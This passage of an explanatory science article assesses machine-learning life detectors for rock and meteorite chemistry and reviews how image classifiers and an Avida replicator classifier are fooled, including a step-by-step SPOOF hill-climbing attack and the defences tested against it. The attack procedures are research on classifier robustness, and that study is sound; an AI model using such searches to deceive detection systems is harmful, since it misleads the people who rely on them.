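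Wong and colleagues acknowledge the gap and point out that nobody can be sure that organic matter in such old rocks is abiotic. They propose making substitutes in the laboratory by reactions that might have occurred on the early Earth. Other researchers have described extraterrestrial organic matter in one layer of the Josefsdal Chert, so meteorites did reach it. The training set included many meteorites, so the scores support the narrower claim that most of the organic matter in the two samples did not come from space. The scores are weaker evidence against lifeless chemistry in hot water underground, which Wong and colleagues accept as a real source of organic molecules.

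The share of rocks that the classifier labelled biotic fell with age, from 93% of those younger than 541 million years to 47% of those older than 2.5 billion years. Heat and pressure may have erased evidence of life from the older rocks, or some of them may contain more organic matter that was never alive, and the classifier cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The claim about the 2.52-billion-year-old rocks concerns photosynthesis. A separate random forest was used to distinguish plants, algae and other photosynthetic organisms from everything else. Five samples from the Gamohaan Formation in South Africa scored between 0.54 and 0.58, below the team's threshold of 0.60. Wong and colleagues argue that five samples all leaning towards photosynthesis are suggestive, and the formation contains well-preserved structures that appear to have been made by photosynthetic microbes. A 2.30-billion-year-old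 Canadian rock that scored 0.64 is the stronger case by score alone.

### LifeTracer: 18 samples and 9,152 features

A day after the Carnegie paper appeared, Saeedi, Buckner and colleagues (2025) described a system called LifeTracer in *Discriminating abiotic and biotic organics in meteorite and terrestrial samples*. They dissolved organic compounds out of eight meteorites and ten samples from Earth, including desert soils, a shale and a piece of lignite (brown coal). They then passed the compounds through two chromatography tubes in sequence to separate molecules that would leave a single tube together. The software turned the output into 9,152 features and recorded whether each was present in each sample.

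A logistic regression on this table labelled held-out samples with over 87% accuracy, or roughly two mistakes in 18. Naphthalene was the strongest sign of a meteorite and appeared in seven of the eight. The strongest sign of an Earth sample was a type of alkylbenzene, found in six of the ten and in one meteorite.

Having 500 times more features than samples is risky. Suppose a coin toss decided the value of every feature in each sample. The chance that a given feature would match the labels of at least 16 of the 18 samples, either as a sign of life or as a sign of its absence, is about 1 in 760, so about a dozen of the 9,152 features would do so by luck. A weighted sum of thousands of features can fit all 18 labels perfectly, even if none of the features is related to life.

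Saeedi and colleagues took the usual precautions against overfitting. They penalised large weights, and they repeatedly trained on 16 samples and tested on the other two, with ten different shuffles. A feature that matched the training labels by luck would match the test labels only by chance, so the 87% accuracy is decent evidence of a real difference between the two groups. They also traced 140 groups of related features to their sources and found that 69 were artefacts or contaminants from the instrument. Setting the weights of those 69 to zero did not change the accuracy.

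Every abiotic sample was a meteorite and every biotic sample came from Earth, so a classifier could pass a test on held-out samples by using any difference between the two sources, whether or not it has to do with life. Some of the best features were polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, molecules of fused carbon rings. On Earth, as Saeedi and colleagues explain, these come from burning fuel such as coal and oil. These fuels formed from living things, but a classifier that detects soot in soil would be little use on a planet where nothing burns. The team included soil from the place where the Murchison meteorite fell, which helps to show what the meteorite might have picked up on landing, but that soil is also from Earth and so can't separate signs of life from other features of Earth.

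LifeTracer's training data included no lifeless samples from Earth and no laboratory mixtures, either of which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Some of the held-out samples were unusual, such as the only piece of lignite, but none was a new kind of abiotic material.

### Molecular diversity

Researchers can also choose in advance a property that they have a chemical reason to expect of life. *Molecular diversity as a biosignature* (Yoffe, Klenner and colleagues, 2025) takes its property from ecology. Ecologists describe a forest by how many species it contains and how evenly individuals are spread among them. The paper treats each amino acid as a species. Glycine and other small amino acids dominate lifeless mixtures, so biotic samples should have a more even spread of amino acids.

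For S compounds with shares p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>S</sub>, the diversity of order q is

D<sub>q</sub> = (p<sub>1</sub><sup>q</sup> + … + p<sub>S</sub><sup>q</sup>)<sup>1/(1−q)</sup>,

and the evenness is (D<sub>q</sub> − 1) / (S − 1), which runs from near 0 to 1. Larger values of q give more weight to the commonest compounds. Take four amino acids and q = 2. If each makes up a quarter of the sample, D is 4 and the evenness is 1. If one makes up 85% and the others 5% each, D is about 1.4 and the evenness about 0.12. The team computed this over a range of q and compared the resulting curves, ignoring which compound was which.

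Their abiotic samples included many meteorites, material that spacecraft brought back from the asteroids Ryugu and Bennu, a laboratory synthesis and a simulation of a lifeless ocean on Saturn's moon Enceladus. They classified each sample by the labels of the samples with the most similar curves. This method scored between about 90 and 100 on a scale where guessing scores 50.

Most of the errors again made biotic samples look abiotic. Fluids from very hot undersea vents, a chert more than 3.1 billion years old and dinosaur eggshells fell between the two main groups, because decay removes some amino acids faster than others and leaves an uneven mixture. Several meteorites, including Nakhla, which comes from Mars, grouped with the biotic samples. Earlier studies had found these meteorites contaminated with material from Earth, so the method was arguably right about the amino acids, but anyone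 who took Nakhla's for Martian would have announced a false discovery. Yoffe and colleagues also list three fragments of the Sutter's Mill meteorite as contaminated. Contamination may also explain one of the Carnegie group's confident false positives, which was a Sutter's Mill sample.

Because the method relies on a single stated property, it is easier to predict what would fool it. A lifeless process would only have to produce amino acids in fairly equal amounts, and Yoffe and colleagues note that long contact with water on an asteroid tends to make the mixture more even. They also simulated radiation damage in Europa's ice, which their samples had not undergone, and found that biotic mixtures looked abiotic only briefly before becoming too sparse to classify.

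The pattern also reverses for fatty acids, where the biotic samples were less even than the abiotic ones because cell membranes need only a few chain lengths. That explanation makes sense for life on Earth, but if an alien family of molecules had an unknown function, a researcher would not know whether high or low evenness should count as evidence of life.

### Molecular assembly

The molecular assembly index measures how hard a molecule is to build by counting the fewest joining steps needed to make it from individual chemical bonds, when any piece already made can be reused. Dodecane, found on Mars, is a chain of 12 carbon atoms with 11 bonds between them. Joining two bonds makes a 2-bond piece, joining two of those makes a 4-bond piece, adding one bond makes 5, joining two of those pieces makes 10, and adding a last bond makes 11, so its index is 5. A molecule with 11 bonds and no repeated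 parts could need 10 steps.

Large amounts of a molecule with a high index are hard to explain without life because each extra step multiplies the number of molecules that chemistry could have made instead. Marshall and colleagues (2021) proposed the threshold in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*. They tested biological samples (bacteria, yeast, seawater, beer and whisky) and lifeless ones (spark-discharge mixtures, sugar-forming reactions, pairs of linked amino acids and extracts of rocks such as granite). They also tested coal, burnt yeast and a set of samples whose origin they didn't know at the time, including one from the Murchison meteorite. Only biological samples exceeded an index of about 15.

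Measuring the index directly requires an instrument that breaks a molecule, selects a fragment and breaks that again. Many spacecraft will carry simpler instruments that break the molecule only once. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a program to estimate the index from the simpler data. They built it from a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and used about 32,600 known molecules from a public American database.

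On molecules held back from training, the mean squared relative error was 0.04, equivalent to a typical error of about 20%, or three steps for a molecule with an index of 15. On new molecules from a different database, it rose to 0.07, or about 26%. In a further test with simulated spectra, the error almost doubled when the program was trained on fragments made at one energy and tested on fragments made at a lower one. A flight instrument would therefore need settings close to those used to produce the training data.

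The program tended to underestimate high indices. Rutter and colleagues regard this as a safeguard, since it makes false alarms less likely, though it also causes some misses. But they also found that the program is more likely to overestimate the indices of heavy molecules that break into unusually many pieces, such as long hydrocarbon chains. Lifeless chemistry can also make these chains, though the program would have to overestimate dodecane's index of 5 threefold for it to reach the threshold.

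This program was trained to estimate assembly indices, not to separate life from non-life, and the 15-step threshold comes entirely from the earlier experiments. Errors in the estimate are therefore easier to tell apart from errors in the threshold than they would be in a random forest. Engineers can reduce the estimation error with better data and calibration, but the threshold's reliability depends on how many lifeless processes chemists have tried. If a lifeless process turned out to make large amounts of a molecule with an index of 20, even a perfect estimate would produce a false positive.

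## 2013 to 2025: image classifiers that are certain about meaningless pictures

When Guttenberg's team suggested in 2021 that artificial spectra might help in attempts to fool chemical classifiers, researchers had been fooling image classifiers for eight years. Pictures are convenient for this because a program can alter them one number at a time, and anyone can see whether a picture labelled "lion" contains a lion. Researchers started with slightly altered photographs and later used patterns that show nothing, which are a closer parallel to a lifeless sample that a detector labels as living.

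### Small changes to real photographs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a different label. They found one for every picture they tried. AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals. The team named such pictures adversarial examples.

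Random changes did much less damage than changes found by a search. When the team added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, the classifier still got about half of them right. Changes found by a search reduced its accuracy to zero, though they were only about a sixteenth as large. Some of the altered digits also fooled classifiers that the search hadn't used. Across six classifiers, the share that did so ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on which classifier the digits were made to fool and which one was tested.

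Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation. Suppose a classifier scores a picture by a weighted sum of its n numbers, as logistic regression does. If every number shifts by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of the weights. No single number has changed by more than ε, but the total effect grows with n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With an ε of 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the score would rise by more than 10, which can be enough to change the label. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but their designers deliberately keep them close to one in many respects because that makes them easier to train.

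### Pictures of nothing

A fooling image is a picture that a classifier assigns to a category with high confidence, although a person would not recognise it as anything in particular. An adversarial example, by contrast, still shows what it showed before it was altered. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced the term "fooling image" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They bred these images with a program that altered pictures at random and kept the picture with the highest confidence so far for each category.

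The researchers tried two ways of building a picture. In the first, every pixel could change independently, and the results looked like television static. Within 50 generations, the search produced static that a network for reading handwritten digits classified with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool, with a median confidence of only 21.59% across its 1,000 categories after 20,000 generations, although static reached at least 99% in 45 of them. In the second, a small formula drew the whole picture, which favoured symmetry and repetition. With this method, AlexNet's median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

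The patterned images often contained a fragment of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had a starfish's orange and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the search only had to produce features that set a category apart from the others, without assembling them into an object. Many images repeated the same feature, and when the team erased some of the copies, the confidence usually fell a little. When the team averaged the confidence of three different networks, the search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 categories.

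### Why a classifier can be certain far from its examples

Image classifiers usually compute a score f for each category and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With K categories, the confidence in category k is

exp(f<sub>k</sub>) / (exp(f<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(f<sub>K</sub>)).

Confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. If one of 1,000 categories scores 10 and the rest score 0, its confidence is about 96%. The result is the same if it scores −90 and the rest score −100. High confidence therefore does not mean that a picture fits any category well, whether there are two categories or 1,000.

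A network could still respond to static by giving all 1,000 categories a probability of 0.1%, so this explains only part of the certainty. The other part is that no example tests the classifier's rule far from the training data, as with the rock unusually rich in one compound. A classifier that separates lions from buses counts everything on the lion side of its boundary as a lion, however far it is from any photograph of one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the region a network assigns to a category may be much larger than the part its training examples occupy. An image deep inside such a region can get a very high score without resembling any of the training examples.

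Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for a common type of network. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of pieces, and within each piece every category's score is a straight-line function of the input. If someone multiplies an input by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters a piece that it never leaves. From then on, the lead of the top category over any rival has the form

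α × d + c,

where c and d are constants and, for almost any starting input, d is greater than zero. The lead then grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1.

The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested the idea on real networks. For one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, they typically had to multiply random noise by about 8 before the confidence reached 99.9%. When they then cut the values back to the range allowed in a picture, 99.9% of the resulting images still received confidence above 95%. The theorem does not cover some designs, such as transformers, but experiments have shown that transformers can fail in the same way.

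Unfamiliar inputs also far outnumber familiar ones. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour picture can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. ImageNet, the collection used to train AlexNet, contains 1.3 million pictures. Gupta and Adami argue that such a large space will contain many fooling images that a search can find.

It is less clear how often a network is confidently wrong about an input nobody searched for. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 samples of random noise to a network that reads digits. It assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those answers was 92.8%. But many values in the noise were outside the range of a real picture, which probably made the result worse. Hein and colleagues kept their noise within that range and blurred it. Their digit-reading network had an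 average confidence of only 46% in its top answer, but a search near the same images raised the average to 100%.

Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network scores an input by how close it is to stored points, so its evidence for every category fades with distance. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that did not confidently mistake any of the 10,000 noise samples for a digit. But its confidence about real digits was also low, averaging about 61%, and attempts to train deeper versions that could resist adversarial examples failed. A classifier has to extend its categories beyond the training examples to be useful, and these experiments suggest that limiting how far they extend can make it less useful.

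A network trained to sort photographs has no correct answer to give for static, so these results are arguably not errors. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that such classifiers learn to distinguish between kinds of object, but not necessarily between objects and arbitrary non-objects. This argument is reasonable for photo-sorting but much weaker for life detection, where "not living" is the right answer for any lifeless sample, however strange. The Avida classifier that Gupta and Adami later attacked with a similar search could give that answer.

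### SPOOF: one pixel at a time

In December 2025, Gupta, Adami and Dolson, in *SPOOF* (2025), showed that a far simpler search than the one Nguyen's team used could produce fooling images. The name stands for Simple Pixel Operations for Out-of-Distribution Fooling. For a chosen category, such as "safety pin", the procedure is:

1. Start with a completely black image and record the classifier's confidence that it shows a safety pin.
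2. Pick a pixel at random, and pick its red, green or blue value.
3. Replace that value with a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Ask the classifier to score the new image.
5. Keep the change if the confidence in "safety pin" has risen, and otherwise undo it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until 50,000 queries have been used.

This method is called greedy hill climbing. The search never accepts a step that lowers the confidence, even if that step might lead to a higher confidence later. It can work without knowing how the classifier works inside, but it needs the exact confidence after every query. The label alone would not be enough, because most single changes alter the confidence only slightly and leave the label the same.

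Gupta and colleagues ran the search for all 1,000 ImageNet categories on three classifiers. AlexNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which scan a picture for local patterns. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which divides the picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another.

| Classifier | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Median share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 2.35% |
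| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 3.62% |

On ResNet-50, the typical fooling image was black except for about 630 of its 50,176 pixels. A person would see a dark square with scattered coloured dots.

The medians make the search look more reliable than it was on the two older networks. Half of AlexNet's categories ended above 96.85%, but the mean was only 75.42%, so the other half must have averaged only a little over 50%. For ResNet-50, the lower half averaged about 60%. On ViT-B/16, almost every category ended close to certainty. It was also the quickest to fool, reaching a median of 95% after 13,700 queries, even though it is more accurate than the other two on real photographs.

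The team also reran the two older methods with a larger budget. With the same average number of queries per category, the version that evolves static did better than SPOOF on AlexNet (a median of 99.91%), about equally well on ViT-B/16 and worse on ResNet-50 (79.51%). SPOOF is therefore not always the strongest attack, but it matters because such a crude method works at all and changes so few pixels. SPOOF took between 12 minutes and 1 hour 40 minutes per classifier, whereas the longer runs with patterned images took more than three days.

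Starting from a white image instead of a black one also led to high confidence, though more slowly. Random noise worked least well as a starting point.

### Adding a category for nonsense

One remedy is to put fooling images in a category of their own and retrain the classifier, much as a life detector might have an "unknown" category. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in 2014. It helped a great deal with AlexNet, whose median confidence in patterned images fell from 88.1% to 11.7% when new ones were bred against the retrained network. It did not help with the digit-recognition network, which still classified unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence after 15 cycles of breeding and retraining.

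Even the success on AlexNet may have been narrower than it looks. When the team showed the retrained network 70 pictures that people had made with the same drawing method and that resembled real objects, it put 45 of them in the new category. It seems to have learned to recognise the drawing program's style, rather than whether a picture is meaningless.

Gupta and colleagues added a 1,001st category to each of their three classifiers, using 12,000 fooling images per retraining and holding back 2,000 of those for checking. They then repeated the attacks. The defence clearly worked in one case, evolved static on ResNet-50, where the classifier's median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. The mean fell less, from 71.5% to 16.1%, so some categories remained easy to fool. SPOOF still reached a median confidence of 99.7% on the same network. The team had allowed it 150,000 queries instead of 50,000,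 because the classifiers' confidence in its images was still rising at the original limit. With the higher limit, it also reached 97.2% on AlexNet and 99.99% on ViT-B/16.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers "no meaningful resilience", but they tested only a weak form of it, retraining the final layer of each network and leaving the rest frozen. The earlier layers convert a picture into a list of features, and the final layer weighs those features to produce the scores. If the frozen layers give a scatter of dots nearly the same features as a photograph of a safety pin, no new set of final-layer weights can separate the two. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a final layer alone is not flexible enough to learn to resist adversarial examples. Nguyen's team retrained the whole network, which may be one reason they had more success with AlexNet.

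### Stronger defences

Hein and colleagues built the search into the training. In each round they took images of random noise, searched near each one for the image that produced the highest confidence, and trained the network to spread its probability for that image evenly over all the categories. For comparison, they trained a second network on the noise without the search and a third in the ordinary way. The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks in their top answer. With ten categories, the lowest possible value is 0.1.

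| Training method | Random noise | Noise found by a search | Photographs from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.764 |
| With random noise | 0.100 | 0.985 | 0.761 |
| With searched-for noise | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.764 |

Training the network on random noise stopped it from being highly confident about random noise, but hardly affected its confidence in noise found by searching for images that fooled it. Training on the searched-for noise fixed both problems without making the network worse at its ordinary task. A network can therefore be accurate without being highly confident about meaningless images, at least when the images are small.

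The last column shows results for CIFAR-100, which contains real photographs sorted into a different set of categories. None of the training methods made the network noticeably less confident about these photographs. This may be a more relevant test for a life detector than static, because a strange rock from another planet would probably resemble the rocks in a training set more than static resembles a photograph.

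Hein's method also did worse in later tests. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several defences by setting a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and counting how many unfamiliar ones also pass. When an attacker altered the images, networks trained with Hein's method accepted on average more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones for CIFAR-10 and more than 80% for CIFAR-100. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) extended the training to familiar images, so that small changes should neither alter the label of a real photograph nor raise the network's confidence in an unfamiliar image.

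Training a network to withstand small changes to photographs does not make its categories match ours. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of such networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. They then tested 17 similarly trained networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. They also describe an earlier experiment in which searching for images that two such networks labelled differently often produced pictures that people could not recognise.

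Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a separate detector to reject unfamiliar inputs. The simplest detector rejects any input the classifier is not confident about. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured how often such detectors rate a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one. Guessing would score 50%. Under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, the simplest detector scored 3.76%, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Their own method adds random noise to an image 25 times and checks whether its familiarity score stays steady, because scores for unfamiliar images tend to fluctuate more. Under the same attack, this method scored between 51% and 59%, a large improvement but not much better than guessing.

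Neither Hein's team nor Stoica's tested its defence against SPOOF. In their experiments, the attacker could change each pixel of a starting image by only a limited amount. SPOOF has no such limit, so it can produce images far from any that the defender used in training.

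## April 2026: the experiment on digital organisms

In December 2025, a search that changed one colour value at a time turned black squares into images that classifiers often labelled with near-certainty. On 13 April 2026, Gupta and Adami posted a paper on almost the same search, applied to Avida programs. They revised it on 22 June for *ALIFE 2026* (2026), the proceedings of that summer's artificial life conference in Waterloo, Ontario, edited by Nehaniv, Lewis, Nichele and colleagues.

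The exhaustive 2021 search had identified every replicator among the 9-mers (strings of nine instructions), so Gupta and Adami could check any of their classifier's results against a complete list.

### Half replicators, half random strings

The researchers split the 36,171 known replicators of length 9 into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets. For each replicator, they added one non-replicator, drawn at random from all 5.43 trillion 9-mers except the known replicators.

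| Set | Replicators | Non-replicators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 28,936 | 28,936 | 57,872 |
| Validation | 3,617 | 3,617 | 7,234 |
| Test | 3,618 | 3,618 | 7,236 |

The training set contains equal numbers of replicators and non-replicators. It includes 80% of all the replicators of this length that exist, but only about one in 188 million of the non-replicators. A shortage of replicator examples would therefore not explain a failure by the classifier. Chemists will never be able to train a detector on most of the possible forms of life.

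The test replicators were also close relatives of the training ones. Most replicators belong to one large cluster, in which every member differs from at least one other by a single letter. If a test replicator has just two such neighbours and the split was random, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them is in the training set. High accuracy on the test replicators is therefore less surprising than it would be on replicators from families absent from the training set.

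### The classifier

The main classifier was a multi-layer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, which passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies all the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Without this function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could do no more than logistic regression.

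A 9-mer goes through the network of Gupta and Adami as follows.

1. The network replaces each letter with a list of 32 numbers that represents that instruction. Training adjusts these numbers, so instructions with similar effects on the answer can end up with similar lists. Nine letters give 288 numbers.
2. A layer of 512 units processes the 288 numbers, and a layer of 256 units processes the results. The curve in both is the GELU, a relative of the ReLU with a smooth bend instead of a corner.
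3. The final layer combines the 256 results into one score and converts it into the probability that the string is a replicator.

The network has about 280,000 adjustable numbers, nearly five for every training example. Its first layer receives every letter together with its position, so the network can learn rules about order, for example that one instruction must come before another.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called binary cross-entropy. If p is the probability that the network assigns to "replicator", the penalty is −ln p when the string is a replicator and −ln(1 − p) when it is not. Mistakes made with more confidence therefore receive a larger penalty. For a non-replicator, the penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99.

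Gupta and Adami trained the network for only ten passes through the data, in batches of 8,192 examples. Each pass had seven or eight batches, so the algorithm adjusted the weights about 80 times at most. To discourage memorisation, they switched off a random tenth of the units at each step and shrank the weights slightly during training. The penalty on both the training and validation sets fell steeply within a few passes and then levelled off.

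### Two mistakes in 7,236

At a threshold of 0.5, the network identified all 3,618 test replicators and 3,616 of the 3,618 non-replicators. It made two false positives and no false negatives, which gives an accuracy of 99.97%, a precision of 99.94% and a recall of 100%. The false positive rate was about one in 1,800. The average penalty was 0.00088, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for the correct label, so the network was nearly always very confident as well as right. (The paper's supplementary tables put the same design at 99.96%, which would mean three mistakes instead of two. Perhaps Gupta and Adami retrained it.)

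By the standard measures, they write, the model has "essentially solved the task". They add that the task was easy, at least with non-replicators drawn in this way, and a comparison with a much simpler rule supports them. Every replicator of length 8 contains v, w and x, the instructions to copy, reserve memory and divide. It is hard to see how a program of length 9 could manage without them. The chance that a random 9-mer contains all three is

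1 − 3(25/26)<sup>9</sup> + 3(24/26)<sup>9</sup> − (23/26)<sup>9</sup>,

or about 2%. A rule that labelled a string "replicator" whenever it contained v, w and x would therefore accept every replicator and reject 98% of the random strings. Its accuracy on this test would be about 99%, with no machine learning at all.

The network made two false positives where the rule would make about 73, so it must have learned much more about what replicators look like. But its score of 99.97% seems less remarkable given that checking for three letters gets 99%.

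### The search

Gupta and Adami then looked for strings that would make the network as confident as possible. They used greedy hill climbing, as in the work on images, with letters in place of colour values. Half the searches started from a string of one repeated letter, such as kkkkkkkkk, the nearest equivalent of a blank canvas. The other half started from a random 9-mer.

At each step, the search changes the letter at one of the nine positions, chosen at random, and the network scores the new string. Each scoring counts as one query, and the search stops after 300 queries.

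If s is the current string, s′ the proposed one and p the network's confidence, the search accepts the change only when

p(s′) > p(s).

The inequality is strict, so the search also rejects a change that leaves the confidence exactly the same.

The rule does not depend on whether a string copies itself, and the search never runs a string in Avida. Nor does the search favour strings that fail to replicate, so it could have ended on a real replicator with a high score. If the network's confidence had been a good guide to self-copying everywhere, the same procedure would have been a fast way to discover replicators. Gupta and Adami call it "spoofing" because it did not reliably find them. A spoofed sequence is a non-replicating 9-mer, found by such a search, that the classifier labels a replicator with high confidence.

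In an invented example, the search starts at kkkkkkkkk with a confidence of 0.001. It tries a w in the third position, the confidence rises to 0.004, and it keeps the w. It tries an m in the eighth position, the confidence drops, and it restores the k. Several more changes fail in the same way. Then a g in the fourth position raises the confidence to 0.03, and the search continues from kkwgkkkkk.

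Gupta and Adami plot two runs, one from each kind of start. Because the search keeps only improvements, the confidence never falls during a run. It stays level while proposed changes fail and rises when one succeeds, until it is close to 1. The plots label several strings the search passed through on the way, and none of these is a replicator. The rise in confidence did not reflect a program gradually gaining the ability to copy itself, or having it briefly.

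### From near zero to certainty

The main experiment consisted of 1,560 searches, 780 from each kind of start. Thirty searches started from each of the 26 single-letter strings. The table gives the mean confidence after a given number of queries.

| Queries | Single-letter start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1375 | 0.0000 |
| 25 | 0.3409 | 0.3203 |
| 50 | 0.7685 | 0.8266 |
| 75 | 0.9532 | 0.9708 |
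| 100 | 0.9973 | 0.9972 |
| 150 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

Unlike the average for AlexNet, this one leaves almost no room for hidden failures. The mean of 780 runs can round to 1.0000 only if every run reached about 96%, so after 150 queries the network was at least 96% confident in every one of the 1,560 strings, and far more confident in most of them. Gupta said in Smith's news release that they could fool the AI every time, whatever the starting sequence, and the results for this network support that claim.

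The random strings began at 0.0000, so the network correctly rejected all of them with great confidence. The single-letter strings began at a mean of 0.1375, which is odd for programs that consist of one instruction repeated nine times. The scores of the 26 single-letter strings add up to about 3.6, so either the network already labelled at least one of them a replicator, or at least eight of them scored well above ordinary random strings. Smith describes the starting programs as ones that the AI "correctly deemed incapable of copying itself", but this may not be true of every single-letter string.

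Strings of a single repeated letter were certainly unlike the training data. The chance that even one appeared among the 28,936 random non-replicators in the training set is less than one in a million. Starting from these strings gave the search a head start, but by 50 queries the runs from random strings were ahead.

All 1,560 runs seem to have attacked the same trained network. They are strong evidence that a search can fool that network from practically any starting point, but they don't show much about how another network would behave. Gupta and Adami also repeated the attack on other network designs and with other search methods, and the results varied more.

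### Queries and edits

The figure of 150 counts queries. In each query, the search proposes a change to the program and the network scores the result, and most queries leave the program unchanged. Smith's "in as few as 150 tries" is therefore more accurate than Universe Today's *Artificial Intelligence is Easily Fooled in the Search for Life*, which describes the AI as classifying the program as life after "as few as 150 tweaks to the code". On a program with nine instructions, 150 tweaks would mean rewriting each position about 17 times.

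A search that scored all 225 one-letter neighbours of a 9-mer before choosing the best would use 225 queries on its first step. Greedy hill climbing takes the first improvement it finds, so it can finish an entire climb in fewer than 225 queries.

The paper does not give the number of accepted changes, but Adami said in an interview for *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* that the AI became perfectly confident "within about 15 changes or so". Over 150 queries, that means the search accepted about one proposal in ten. Since a 9-mer has only nine positions, at least six of the 15 changes must have replaced a letter that the search itself had put there.

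"As few as" is also misleading, because it suggests that 150 queries was the best case, when practically every run had succeeded by then. The mean confidence was 0.83 after 50 queries, so many of the runs from random strings must have succeeded much sooner.

Smith writes that "just a few tweaks" were enough, but fifteen changes can replace every letter in a nine-letter string. The phrase sounds like a description of the adversarial photographs of 2013, where pixel changes that a person could hardly see led AlexNet to answer "ostrich". The most common endpoint from starts that repeated a single letter was yvwgwcwwb, which contains six different letters. A search that reached it from any of the other 20 letters had to change every position.

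The experiment shows that the network wrongly classifies some strings as alive with near-total confidence, and that a simple search can reach such a string from any of the starting points it tried. It does not show that a small disturbance to a lifeless sample makes it look alive, so the spoofed sequences are closer to fooling images than to adversarial examples.

### Where the searches ended

None of the 1,560 searches ended at a replicator. Gupta and Adami could be sure of this because they had the full list of replicators. Without such a list, a chemist with 1,560 strange samples that a classifier had labelled "living" would have to investigate each one.

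Some strings turned up repeatedly. The table lists those named in the paper, with the number of runs that ended at each. The final column shows which of the instructions v, w and x the string lacks.

| Endpoint | Single-letter starts | Random starts | Missing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| yvwgwcwwb | 14 | 8 or fewer | x (divide) |
| nfrwfcgbb | 12 | 8 or fewer | v (copy), x (divide) |
| wwwgcxggn | 12 | 8 | v (copy) |
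| vvwcfwvcv | 12 or fewer | 12 | x (divide) |

Gupta and Adami say the searches converged on "a small set of terminal strings" and conclude that the network has a limited number of strong attractors, strings towards which searches from many places climb. The repeats can't be a coincidence, because if the 780 searches in each half had ended at random 9-mers, the chance of any two in the same half matching would be less than one in ten million. But the set is not that small. In each half, the most common endpoint accounts for under 2% of the runs, and the counts imply at least 65 different endpoints for the single-letter starts and at least 97 for the random ones.

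These strings may also not all be true peaks, with a higher score than any of their 225 neighbours. A search that stays at one string for its last 150 queries will have tried only about half of the neighbours. Computers also store probabilities with limited precision, so once the confidence rounds to exactly 1, no change can raise it and the search stays where it is. Scoring all 225 neighbours of each string would show which are true peaks. None of this affects the finding that the strings are false positives.

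Gupta and Adami measured how close the endpoints were to working programs using the Hamming distance to the nearest replicator, which is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. For example, yvwgwcwwb and yvwgwcxwb are at distance 1. Most of the endpoints were at distance 3 or 4, which they describe as "only a few mutations away". They suggest that replicators are surrounded by a shell of near-misses, which have the right general features but break the exact rules.

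Whether 3 or 4 is close depends on how far away an ordinary string is. From any given 9-mer, the number of strings at distance d is

C(9, d) × 25<sup>d</sup>,

where C(9, d) is the number of ways to choose d positions out of nine. Adding these up gives about 1.3 million strings within distance 3 of a replicator and about 51 million within distance 4. Multiplying by 36,171 replicators, and ignoring the overlaps, shows that at most 0.9% of all 9-mers are within distance 3 of some replicator and at most 34% are within distance 4. The true shares are smaller, because the replicators are bunched together and their surroundings overlap.

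An endpoint at distance 3 is therefore unusually close to a replicator, and the search must have moved towards the replicators to get there. Distance 4 is weaker evidence, since as many as a third of random strings might be that close. Almost half the letters in such a string are also wrong, so "near-miss" overstates its similarity to a replicator.

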